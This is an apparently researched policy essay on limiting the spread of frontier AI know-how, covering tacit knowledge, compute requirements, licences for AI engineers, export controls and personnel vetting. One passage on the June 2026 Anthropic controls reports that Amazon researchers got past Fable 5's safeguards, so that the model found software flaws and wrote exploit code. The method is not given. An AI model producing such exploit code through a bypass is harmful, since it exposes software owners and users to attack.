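Diagnosing failures may be the most tacit skill of the three. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer when they used an older training procedure and processed more than 128 examples at a time. Others showed that the older procedure comes close to the newer one with the right settings, though researchers had long thought it was simply worse. A run can fail because the idea is bad or because the settings are wrong, and an engineer who has seen many failed runs will probably be better at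 guessing which. This evidence comes from the limitations section of a technical paper, so it is much weaker than dozens of interviews with practitioners.

How easily tacit knowledge can be passed on depends on its kind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, following Collins, distinguishes knowledge that people can put into words once direct contact has revealed it from skills too complex or unconscious to explain. A list of settings that failed is the first kind, since it is easy to explain once someone asks for it. If much of the craft of training large models is like this, one departing engineer could pass on a lot of it in a few conversations.

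### What a lone expert could do with a few chips

A researcher who leaves a leading laboratory keeps this knowledge but loses access to the laboratory's computers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much that matters, using 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original paper on each innovation to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Scher cites the study's estimate that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. The Transformer was developed on a single machine with eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures had less than a tenth of the power of one H100.

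If these numbers are right, a lone expert could do important research with equipment that fits in a cupboard. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries either.

The estimate probably overstates what a lone expert could do. It covers ideas that worked and that big companies later adopted, and it leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas in larger models. Someone starting today doesn't know which ideas will succeed. The hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled in power each year, and if that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about a thousand H100s. However, a shortage of hardware could push researchers towards experiments that need less of it, and Barnett could not count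 innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of innovations by training small models with and without particular improvements and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements gave a modest saving that stayed about the same at every size they tested. The Transformer's saving was larger for harder targets. It needed about an eighth of the compute of the older kind of network to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The trend implies that, at the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, the switch to early Transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. That is a long extrapolation, because the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

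The two findings are consistent, as the Transformer shows. It was cheap to invent, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained very large models. A lone expert might therefore have an equally important idea, see only a small improvement and not realise its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even look harmful in small models but prove useful in large ones. Testing such ideas properly would take a large cluster, which is hard to hide.

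*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Perhaps researchers found methods that favour large models because their companies kept building larger ones. If governments froze compute, the same people might look for methods that suit small models and find more of them than the historical record implies. Past data can't rule this out, because the field has never worked under such a freeze.

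For now, an expert seems more dangerous when supplying ideas to a well-equipped laboratory than when trying to build a frontier model alone. A government that fears a rival state therefore has reason to care where its researchers go next. It has less reason to watch every former researcher who owns a few chips, although a government trying to prevent all dangerous research could not ignore them completely.

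### Delay and denial

Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A country without it will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but a determined one with enough resources will usually succeed. The cases above mostly support this view. Livermore lost two and a half years and Vector about five, but both succeeded. Iraq is the best counterexample. It bought a great deal of foreign equipment but had not built a bomb by 1991, after roughly fifteen years, and MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a lack of skilled staff. But Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, and the Gulf War ended the programme before anyone could see whether it would succeed.

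A capable rival in AI starts from a much better position than any of these. *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion that DeepSeek trained its model more efficiently. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had spent their whole careers in China, so the company had not depended mainly on people returning from American laboratories. Published work helped a great deal. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and other organisations had developed the other 12.

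No one has measured how long a rival like this would be held back if it could not hire anyone from the leading companies. Livermore's two and a half years seem a reasonable upper guide, because its staff had the documents and materials but little experience. AI researchers can learn faster than bomb designers could, since they can run many small experiments in the time it took to prepare one nuclear test. A rival that already trains large models also has less to learn. This evidence is consistent with a delay of some months for a particular unpublished method, and perhaps a year or two if the rival lost all contact with people at the frontier, but these figures are a guess by analogy and assume that the rival has enough chips. A country with no large laboratory would take longer, partly because it would also lack the compute and the organisation.

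The delay could grow if leading companies published less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* notes that companies may keep their best methods to themselves, which would slow everyone trying to catch up. In its model, followers still catch up in the long run, provided that the field as a whole keeps sharing some progress. Secrecy and limits on hiring would work better together, because a rival without access to the papers could hire people who know the methods, and published papers would reduce its need to hire them.

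Denial would require much more. A government would have to keep every person with the skill out of reach and stop anyone elsewhere from rediscovering it, even though everyone already knows that large language models work. A government can stay ahead of a rival without denial. If it wants to prevent dangerous AI altogether, controls on researchers provide only time, which is valuable if used to negotiate an agreement or make the systems safer.

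An international halt might reduce the skill itself, which keeping experts at home cannot do. If nobody ran very large training jobs for ten or twenty years, the engineers who knew how would retire or lose practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of bomb designers. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also warned that related industries, such as nuclear power, would preserve many of the skills. Ordinary commercial work on smaller models would do the same for AI, unless AI systems had by then taken over the experts' work. The old code would also still run.

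## Personal licences for AI engineers and researchers

Under a personal licensing system, people could still learn how to build frontier models, but they would need a licence to build one. Surgery works the same way, since anyone may read a surgery textbook but it is illegal to operate on someone without a licence. Licensing could therefore be useful even after the knowledge had spread.

A full licensing scheme has five parts. An entry standard, usually a degree and an exam, determines who may get a licence. A scope of practice defines the work that only licence holders may do. Licence holders owe the public a duty that can override the wishes of a client or employer. A board can suspend them if they neglect this duty, and the law punishes people who do the work without a licence. Without that penalty, the licence is only a certificate, which might help someone get a job but isn't required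 to do the work.

### Licences for models, companies and users

Most proposals to "license AI" would have required nothing of individual engineers. In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) quotes and criticises this proposal. Also in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that release powerful general-purpose models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, explains that these companies would have had to test their models, report incidents and accept audits. Neither proposal had become federal policy by the time of the presidential order of June 2026.

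*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides a licensing scheme into stages. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model and another to release it, but OpenAI's engineers would not need licences. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham came slightly closer to a personal licence, because senior executives would have had to certify every year that their company obeyed the rules. But the company would still have held the licence, and only companies with very large numbers of users and sales would have needed one.

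An "AI driver's licence" would apply to individual users of advanced AI systems rather than to the people who build them. Users would take a short course on safe and ethical use, and companies would have to check that their customers had passed it. This might reduce careless misuse, but it would not affect who can train a model.

### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, has made the fullest case for licensing AI engineers, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. One example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19, some of which went from design to use in hospitals within four weeks. Sharma cites a review of 731 models for diagnosing patients or predicting their illness, only five of which performed adequately in sound studies.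 Another review found that none of 62 models that read chest scans was fit for clinical use.

These are failures of ordinary competence. Sharma mainly aims to protect the public from badly made products, rather than to stop dangerous frontier systems or keep know-how from a rival state. The scheme might also help stop dangerous frontier systems, since a profession could forbid reckless projects as well as careless ones.

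The scheme would start with accredited university courses that include safety and ethics. A federal board would then license everyone who builds commercial AI. Sharma would draw half the board's members from outside the profession, and might leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Professional associations would write detailed technical standards. Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues or the public, and could fine engineers, order them to retrain, or suspend or revoke their licences.

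The board would also define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model would. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but engineers would not know whether the law applied to their work until the board decided.

Malpractice law would provide another penalty. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is too careless, but in a malpractice case it has to judge a professional by what expert witnesses say competent members of the profession do. An engineer who had followed accepted practice would therefore have a good defence, even if only a respectable minority of experts accepted it. One who had ignored accepted practice could owe damages to any member of the public whom the product foreseeably harmed, and no contract could remove that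 liability. American courts have refused to treat computer specialists this way, partly because the field has no licensing system.

Large teams make it hard to say who was at fault. Sharma would hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, based on a ruling about a hotel walkway in Kansas City that collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The engineer whose seal was on the final design argued that each member of the design team answered only for their own part, but the profession's disciplinary committee held that engineer responsible for the whole design.

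Sharma argues that professional rules would limit what employers could order engineers to do. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the AI profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Companies would probably also pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, so they would have a financial reason not to give such orders.

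This reply is convincing where the profession has already agreed on a rule and the employer can't find anyone else to do the work. A hospital cannot legally replace its surgeons with unlicensed ones, but an AI company might move a project to another country, or to staff whose work fell outside the board's definition. And an engineer who thought a training run was dangerous could not refuse on professional grounds if the profession had never discussed the matter.

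Experts may not agree on enough rules to make the system work. Choi (2024) notes in *AI Malpractice* that there is little agreement on what duties AI builders should have. Choi would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if no one was careless, and later add the malpractice standard for work that depends on expert judgement. But Sharma argues that a young field needs professional institutions because they would force it to develop standards. Medicine developed in roughly this way, but over many decades.

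A witness mentioned Sharma's idea at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a lighter version, a "Hinton Oath" that young engineers would take at a ceremony like the one for new medical students. An oath might affect how engineers think about their work, but without a board and penalties it is not a licence.

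### Reactor operators and software engineers

The United States has tried personal licences in two technical fields that resemble AI in different ways. Anyone who works the controls of a commercial or research reactor, other than a supervised trainee, must have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The federal rules in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987) define controls as mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or reactivity (roughly, how fast its chain reaction is growing or dying away). Operators can therefore tell exactly which actions require a licence.

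An applicant for a reactor operator's licence needs a future employer to request the exam in writing, certify the applicant's training and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes a written exam of 75 multiple-choice questions, and an archived version of the NRC's guide also lists a walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator. Applicants must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after each later one.

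eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* limits a reactor operator's licence to the plant and controls it names, and the holder cannot transfer it. Operators need a medical examination every two years, and those who stop doing the job must meet further conditions before returning to the controls. About 3,600 people hold active licences for power reactors and 350 for other reactors, according to NRC's *Operator Licensing*. These figures show that a government can examine a few thousand specialists in detail and that employers will cooperate, though they don't measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

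The attempt to license software engineers went much worse. Professional engineers in the United States take exams written by NCEES, a national council of licensing boards. Ten of those boards supported a new software exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and the council first offered it in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates over five sittings. In April 2017 only 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE 2018). The council reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. The council's own board voted in February 2018 to discontinue the software exam, which ended in 2019.

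The council's director of exams, Tim Miller, told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take the exam if the boards weren't regulating the profession. Software engineers could do the same work without taking it, whereas reactor operators had to pass the NRC's exam to do their job. A power company that let someone operate a reactor without passing would presumably put its own licence at risk.

Reactors are also fixed facilities, but this advantage seems to matter less for attracting candidates. Chemical engineers work in many kinds of plant, and hundreds of them still took their exam. A fixed facility helps more with deciding what to test, because the examiner can ask about the actual equipment, and with enforcement, because everyone in the control room can see who is operating it.

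Sharma's scheme would make the licence compulsory, which would avoid the main cause of the software exam's failure. But it would be far larger than the NRC's scheme. Sharma wants to license everyone who builds commercial AI, and the CSET estimate of 519,000 Americans developing AI systems is about 130 times the number of reactor operators, who total about 3,950 across the two groups. A licence for frontier work alone would be much easier to run, because the leading AI companies have an estimated 5,000 technical staff, which is close to the number of reactor operators.

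### Effects on wages, entry and quality

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. Economists typically study the effects of licensing by comparing places that license an occupation with places that don't, or the same place before and after a change in the law. A 2015 White House report, cited by Guha and colleagues, found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupation and that unlicensed workers earn less than licensed ones with similar education and experience. In the wider evidence, some studies report that licensing raises wages and employment, while others report that it lowers them.

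Whether licensing improves quality seems to depend on whether the occupation was already regulated. Studies found that licensing improved the service in health care occupations that had no earlier regulation, including one study, cited by Guha and colleagues, of early midwifery laws and maternal deaths. Some evidence, including research on accountants, also suggests that making an existing licence harder to get brings diminishing gains. AI engineers have no licence now, so they are more like the midwives, but researchers can count maternal deaths and have no equivalent measure for the safety of frontier research.

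Some licensing requirements have little to do with safety. Sharma concedes that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, but argues that such cases don't discredit licences for difficult and dangerous work. Licensing has also served to exclude people. Guha and colleagues cite one historical account in which licences, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in medicine and plumbing. In AI, requiring an accredited degree would shut out self-taught engineers, and could also shut out many who trained abroad if the licensing board recognised only American courses.

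Economists usually see lower entry into a profession as a drawback of licensing. A government that wants to slow dangerous research might see it as a benefit, provided that the people kept out did not go to work somewhere less careful. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival would not benefit from lower entry, and would want a licence that was quick to get.

### Objections from Stanford and Brookings

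Guha and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, doubt that the US government could run a licensing system for AI. An agency would have to decide which skills matter, approve courses and exams, watch for violations and revoke licences, and the government already struggles to hire people with technical expertise. They direct most of their criticism at licences for models, which are also difficult because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A personal licence partly avoids this problem, because an examiner can test an engineer's knowledge without predicting how a model will be used.

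The government could also leave much of the work to industry. Power companies are allowed to write their own operators' exams, subject to the NRC's approval, and Sharma would let engineers set their own standards. But this strengthens another of the Stanford group's objections, that established companies and professionals tend to capture licensing boards. To counter this, Sharma would give outsiders half the seats and let the competition authorities act against abuses. The outsiders would need to understand the subject well enough to disagree with the engineers, so the government would still need experts of its own. Boards can also be too weak to discipline anyone, and Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards are short of staff and money.

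Brookings published a similar warning from a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which issues more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In his experience, licences protected the companies that held them from competition and gave them political power, which they used to weaken their obligations. This objection is strong against licensing a few large AI companies but weaker against personal licences because, as Sharma argues, engineers could take theirs with them when they left to start a competitor. They would still need money and chips.

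The former chairman also expects "pirate AI". The commission once shut down an illegal radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter, and anyone can now download an open model and modify it on similar equipment. Guha and colleagues likewise think that AI licences would be especially easy to evade, above all outside the United States. Licensing frontier developers could still work despite some piracy, since a modified open model is usually less capable than the best ones. But pirate AI would, if anything, be harder to detect than pirate radio, because training a model in an attic produces no broadcast for inspectors to trace by driving around with detection equipment, as they can with an illegal station.

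### Research without a settled practice

Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source projects, arguing that a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This is reasonable for protecting customers, but if the aim is to prevent dangerous AI, it exempts the people who matter most, because researchers find the methods that make models more capable. At a frontier company, the same person might invent a training method and use it in a commercial model a few months later.

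Removing the exemption would create a different problem, because malpractice law compares a professional with competent colleagues doing similar work, and a researcher who tries something new has no such colleagues. Exams have a similar weakness. An examiner in 2021 would probably have accepted the mistaken 2020 rule on model size and training data as correct. If an AI manual took six years to prepare, as one edition of psychiatrists' diagnostic manual did, it would be badly out of date before anyone took an exam on it.

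An exam could still cover procedures that don't depend on the latest research. Researchers could show they know how to protect a model's weights, when to stop a training run, how to test for dangerous abilities and whom to tell about a bad result. The NRC tests reactor operators this way, because it needs them to run a particular plant safely, not to be good physicists. Such a licence would make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't stop a careful researcher from making a dangerous discovery. Requiring a licence merely to publish ideas would also raise constitutional questions about free speech.

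Suppose an unlicensed engineer rents eight H100s, enough for a good deal of useful research, to work on a new training method. Under Sharma's scheme, the engineer wouldn't break any rules until the work became a commercial product. A stricter law could forbid the research too, but it would be hard to enforce. Professional boards rely heavily on complaints, and this engineer has no patients, customers or colleagues to complain. Only the cloud company knows about the rental, but the engineer is one small customer among many, and the company can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model for research or for a school project.

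### A licence to use large amounts of compute

A narrower rule would require a personal licence only for very large computing jobs. No government has tried this. The state would license data centres, as Smith suggests, and they could run a job above a certain size only if a licensed person had approved it. That person would be responsible for the whole training run, like the engineer whose seal was on the walkway design.

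This version has most of the features that make the reactor licence work. The data centre is a fixed facility, its owner could lose its own licence, and nobody can legally do the job without the credential. The small experiment on eight chips would still fall outside the rule, but the researcher would need a licence holder's approval to test the idea in a much larger model. The rule would also apply to few enough people for an agency to examine each one properly.

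The limit would be hard to set. Guha and colleagues point out that smaller models keep matching the performance of larger ones, so a rule based on compute can miss the models that matter. The limit would also have to keep falling as methods improved, and each reduction would bring in more companies and universities, until the scheme lost the advantage of being small. Engineers might also split a large job into several that each fell below the limit, so data centres would have to share information about their customers.

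If the data centre and the developer already had licences, a personal licence would mainly add an engineer who could refuse a reckless order. The engineer would have a strong reason to refuse, because complying could mean losing the right to run large jobs at every licensed data centre. An engineer dismissed for refusing could take the licence to another employer. A company might respond by appointing a licence holder who approved everything. The board could punish that person afterwards, but this would not undo any serious harm the model had already caused.

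Even a well-run compute licence would bind only people who use data centres in countries that enforce it, and a government with a secret project would not ask its engineers for one. A licence would also do very little to protect a country's secrets. An engineer who lost the licence by moving to a rival state would still have the knowledge, and Sharma wants licensed engineers to share safety information with people outside their companies. A government worried about leaks would need background checks as well as an exam to decide whom to trust before giving anyone access.

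## Security vetting and access by nationality

Employers vet people to decide whom to trust with secrets, but they can apply a nationality rule just by checking a passport. Suppose an AI laboratory employs a Canadian with a clean record and an American who secretly takes money from a foreign intelligence service. A nationality rule would restrict the Canadian but not the American, while a good background check might do the reverse. Governments often combine the two, but American export law starts with nationality.

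### The deemed-export rule, step by step

Under the deemed-export rule, an American employer that wants to show technology to an employee has to work out whether the technology is controlled, whether the employee is a foreign person, which country counts as the employee's, and whether showing that technology to someone from that country requires a licence.

The rule covers source code and technology, which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A drawing of a centrifuge part counts as technology because an engineer could use it to make the part. Letting a colleague read the drawing, or explaining it in casual conversation, is enough for the rule to apply, even if nothing leaves the building.

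Whether the rule applies also depends on the colleague's immigration status. A Chinese citizen on a work visa is a foreign person, but one with a green card is a permanent resident and falls outside the rule. If someone has held citizenship or permanent residence in several countries, the Commerce Department counts the most recent, so it treats an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian as Canadian. Under its separate, stricter rules for weapons, the State Department counts every citizenship a person has ever held, so it still treats the same engineer as Chinese.

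Whether the employer needs a licence depends on how sensitive the technology is and which country is involved. Some technology can go to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide.

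Two exemptions remove much scientific work from the rule. The first covers published information, so anyone may discuss a paper that is already online. The second covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided they have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or security reasons. A university group that plans to publish its training method can usually work with anyone, but a company that keeps the same method secret cannot rely on the second exemption.

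The company may not need an exemption, though, because most knowledge of how to train language models is not on the control list. Until June 2026, the rule seems to have affected AI laboratories mainly when their work involved something else the government controlled, such as advanced chips or weapons.

### A Chinese engineer and a weapons test

A manager at an American laboratory might ask an engineer, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer would type in several hundred questions and grade the answers.

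Khawam and Schnabel argue in a July 2026 Just Security article that a model's output can itself be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. This matters when an engineer reading the output is a foreign person from China. If the model repeats a textbook, the information is already public and therefore exempt. If it works out an unpublished way to produce a controlled pathogen, the laboratory may have exported that method to China as soon as the engineer reads it. The laboratory could hardly call this fundamental research, since it would not intend to publish the method.

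Nobody can sort the model's answers in advance, because the test is meant to find out what the model knows. The laboratory could apply for a Commerce Department licence, but some answers might instead fall under the weapons rules of the State Department, which has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel expect laboratories to keep these employees out of certain weapons tests but let them use the model for other work.

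An American colleague could run the test that afternoon, and the deemed-export rule would not require anyone to check this colleague for debts, a criminal record or a second employer in Beijing.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

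The licence order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check before it suspended both models.

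Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to do this. Letters that privately tell a company it needs a licence are routine in the chip trade, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but they normally concern particular customers. This one applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises two further problems:

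- Technology has to be information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the item for which anyone needed these models.
- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

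The objection about remote access is strong for customers, who type questions and receive answers, but probably weaker for Anthropic's own engineers, some of whom presumably handle the code and weights directly. Mayer Brown also accepts that the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis, given these models' reported hacking abilities.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also exempted those institutions' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement. Foreign staff at Anthropic had therefore been unable to lawfully use their employer's most capable model for two weeks unless they obtained a licence. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick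 withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. It promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research, none of which involved vetting employees. The government had restricted people by nationality because it was worried about the product's safeguards, and it lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed the product.

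The order's main advantage was speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that members of both parties criticised the bureau at the hearing, and that Democrats objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. So the June order may still influence how laboratories behave, though it lasted only 18 days.

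### Memorandum 11 and what followed

About a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed a memorandum that could make it easier for laboratories to employ foreign staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but companies can decline and agencies can offer other help instead. The memorandum does not specify whom the government would check or what would count against them.

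Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the June presidential order after companies objected. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that a general rule like the one in the Anthropic letter would make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. That may overstate the legal problem, since a government could grant licences, but each laboratory would need many of them.

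The government has since paid more attention to which organisations get new models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners who received their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. If the June letter is a guide, an approved company's foreign employees would get access along with the rest of its staff. Officials would then vet the employer and leave it to decide which employees to trust.

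Meanwhile, the written rules became looser. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule that mainly covers access to chips but also removed an export control on the weights of certain advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025, as part of a package that the bureau says it never enforced. The government can presumably still send a company another private letter, but laboratories now have less guidance for determining in advance which foreign employees may handle their weights.

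Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September that would require some Pentagon AI suppliers to describe how they vet personnel and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. The bill would not set a standard that employees had to meet.

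The 120-day period in Memorandum 11 ended in early October. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reported that on 7 October Banks was still urging the Pentagon to ask laboratories what counterintelligence measures they had and which employees had access to their most sensitive assets. If the partnerships had begun by then, they had apparently not resolved these questions to Banks's satisfaction.

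### Checks graded by access

Khawam and Schnabel propose that laboratories use technology control plans, as defence contractors, chip companies and universities have done for decades. These plans are an employer's written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

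An aerospace company can log who opened each drawing, but an AI laboratory would need different records because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore propose that laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. If the Chinese engineer in the example accidentally saw controlled information, the laboratory would at least have a record to show the government.

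Employees with more access would face stricter vetting. For most employees, the laboratory would only confirm their immigration status and check names against government lists.

For people who use unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests, the plan would use the arms-export test for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the few people who could move the weights or switch off safeguards, laboratories could adapt the US government's security clearance guidelines. Those guidelines cover foreign influence, divided loyalty and money problems, and provide for continued checks after hiring.

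This plan assesses trust much better than a nationality rule does, but it does not fully separate trust from nationality. A researcher who flies to Shanghai every year and phones parents there every week has, for ordinary reasons, both the regular travel and the continuing contact that count in the test. An American with no family abroad would pass easily. A careful examiner can allow for this, but a nervous employer may find it easier to reject the researcher.

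Laboratories would also have trouble doing these checks themselves. Most are headquartered in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. A spy could learn from the report what investigators knew.

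Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the evidence and give the laboratory only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California procedures for a short list of sensitive jobs. Either change would remove a protection against mistakes. If officials confused an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant might lose the job without learning why, and could not correct the error. A right to appeal to an independent reviewer who could see the evidence would reduce this problem, but would not help someone who needed the job that month.

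Under discrimination law, American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, except for jobs that require a security clearance. They also may not prefer citizens over refugees, asylees and most permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export law does not require this preference, because it does not count these groups as foreign persons. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and asylees in the mistaken belief that export rules forbade it. The department dropped the case in 2025, but an AI laboratory that excluded every Chinese-born applicant would take a similar legal risk, especially if some of them were American citizens.

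The limits in the arms-export rules are harder to remove. Better vetting would not change the policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so even the most trusted of them would be barred from controlled weapons information. Khawam and Schnabel accept this for a small set of jobs. This compromise is reasonable if laboratories can keep weapons tests separate from ordinary research, but separating them will get harder if ordinary models produce such information more often.

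### Pathogens and the British scheme

Governments already vet individuals in some sensitive fields. In the United States, anyone who wants access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. In Britain, many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can start postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence.

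| | US deemed-export licence | FBI pathogen check | UK scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Foreign persons, for certain controlled technology | Everyone with access, including Americans | Most foreign nationals in sensitive subjects |
| What officials examine | Technology, country and résumé | Criminal, immigration, mental health and other records | Research plans, background and funding |
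| Role of nationality | Decides who needs a licence | Excludes nationals of a few states, unless they are permanent residents | Decides who needs a certificate |
| When officials check again | When the licence expires or the work changes | At least every three years | When the course or research post changes |

The FBI check is closer to a pure test of trustworthiness, though a narrow one. Officials check each applicant against a legal list of disqualifications, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution and links to terrorism. A clear list is quick to apply and leaves little room for prejudice, but it does not cover whether an applicant is lonely, angry or short of money. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must therefore also assess the suitability of their staff, and keep doing so for as long as those staff have access.

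The FBI can run this system because dangerous pathogens are kept in known places. In recent years between 200 and 300 organisations have been registered to hold them, and each must name the people who have access. Model weights at the leading companies are similar, since a company can list who has access to them. Knowledge of how to train a model is different, because staff carry it with them wherever they go.

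The British scheme tries to control that kind of knowledge by deciding who may acquire it. The Foreign Office judges whether a person's proposed work could help a foreign weapons programme. British citizens are exempt, as are citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries. Each certificate covers one course or research post, so officials consider what someone intends to study as well as their nationality.

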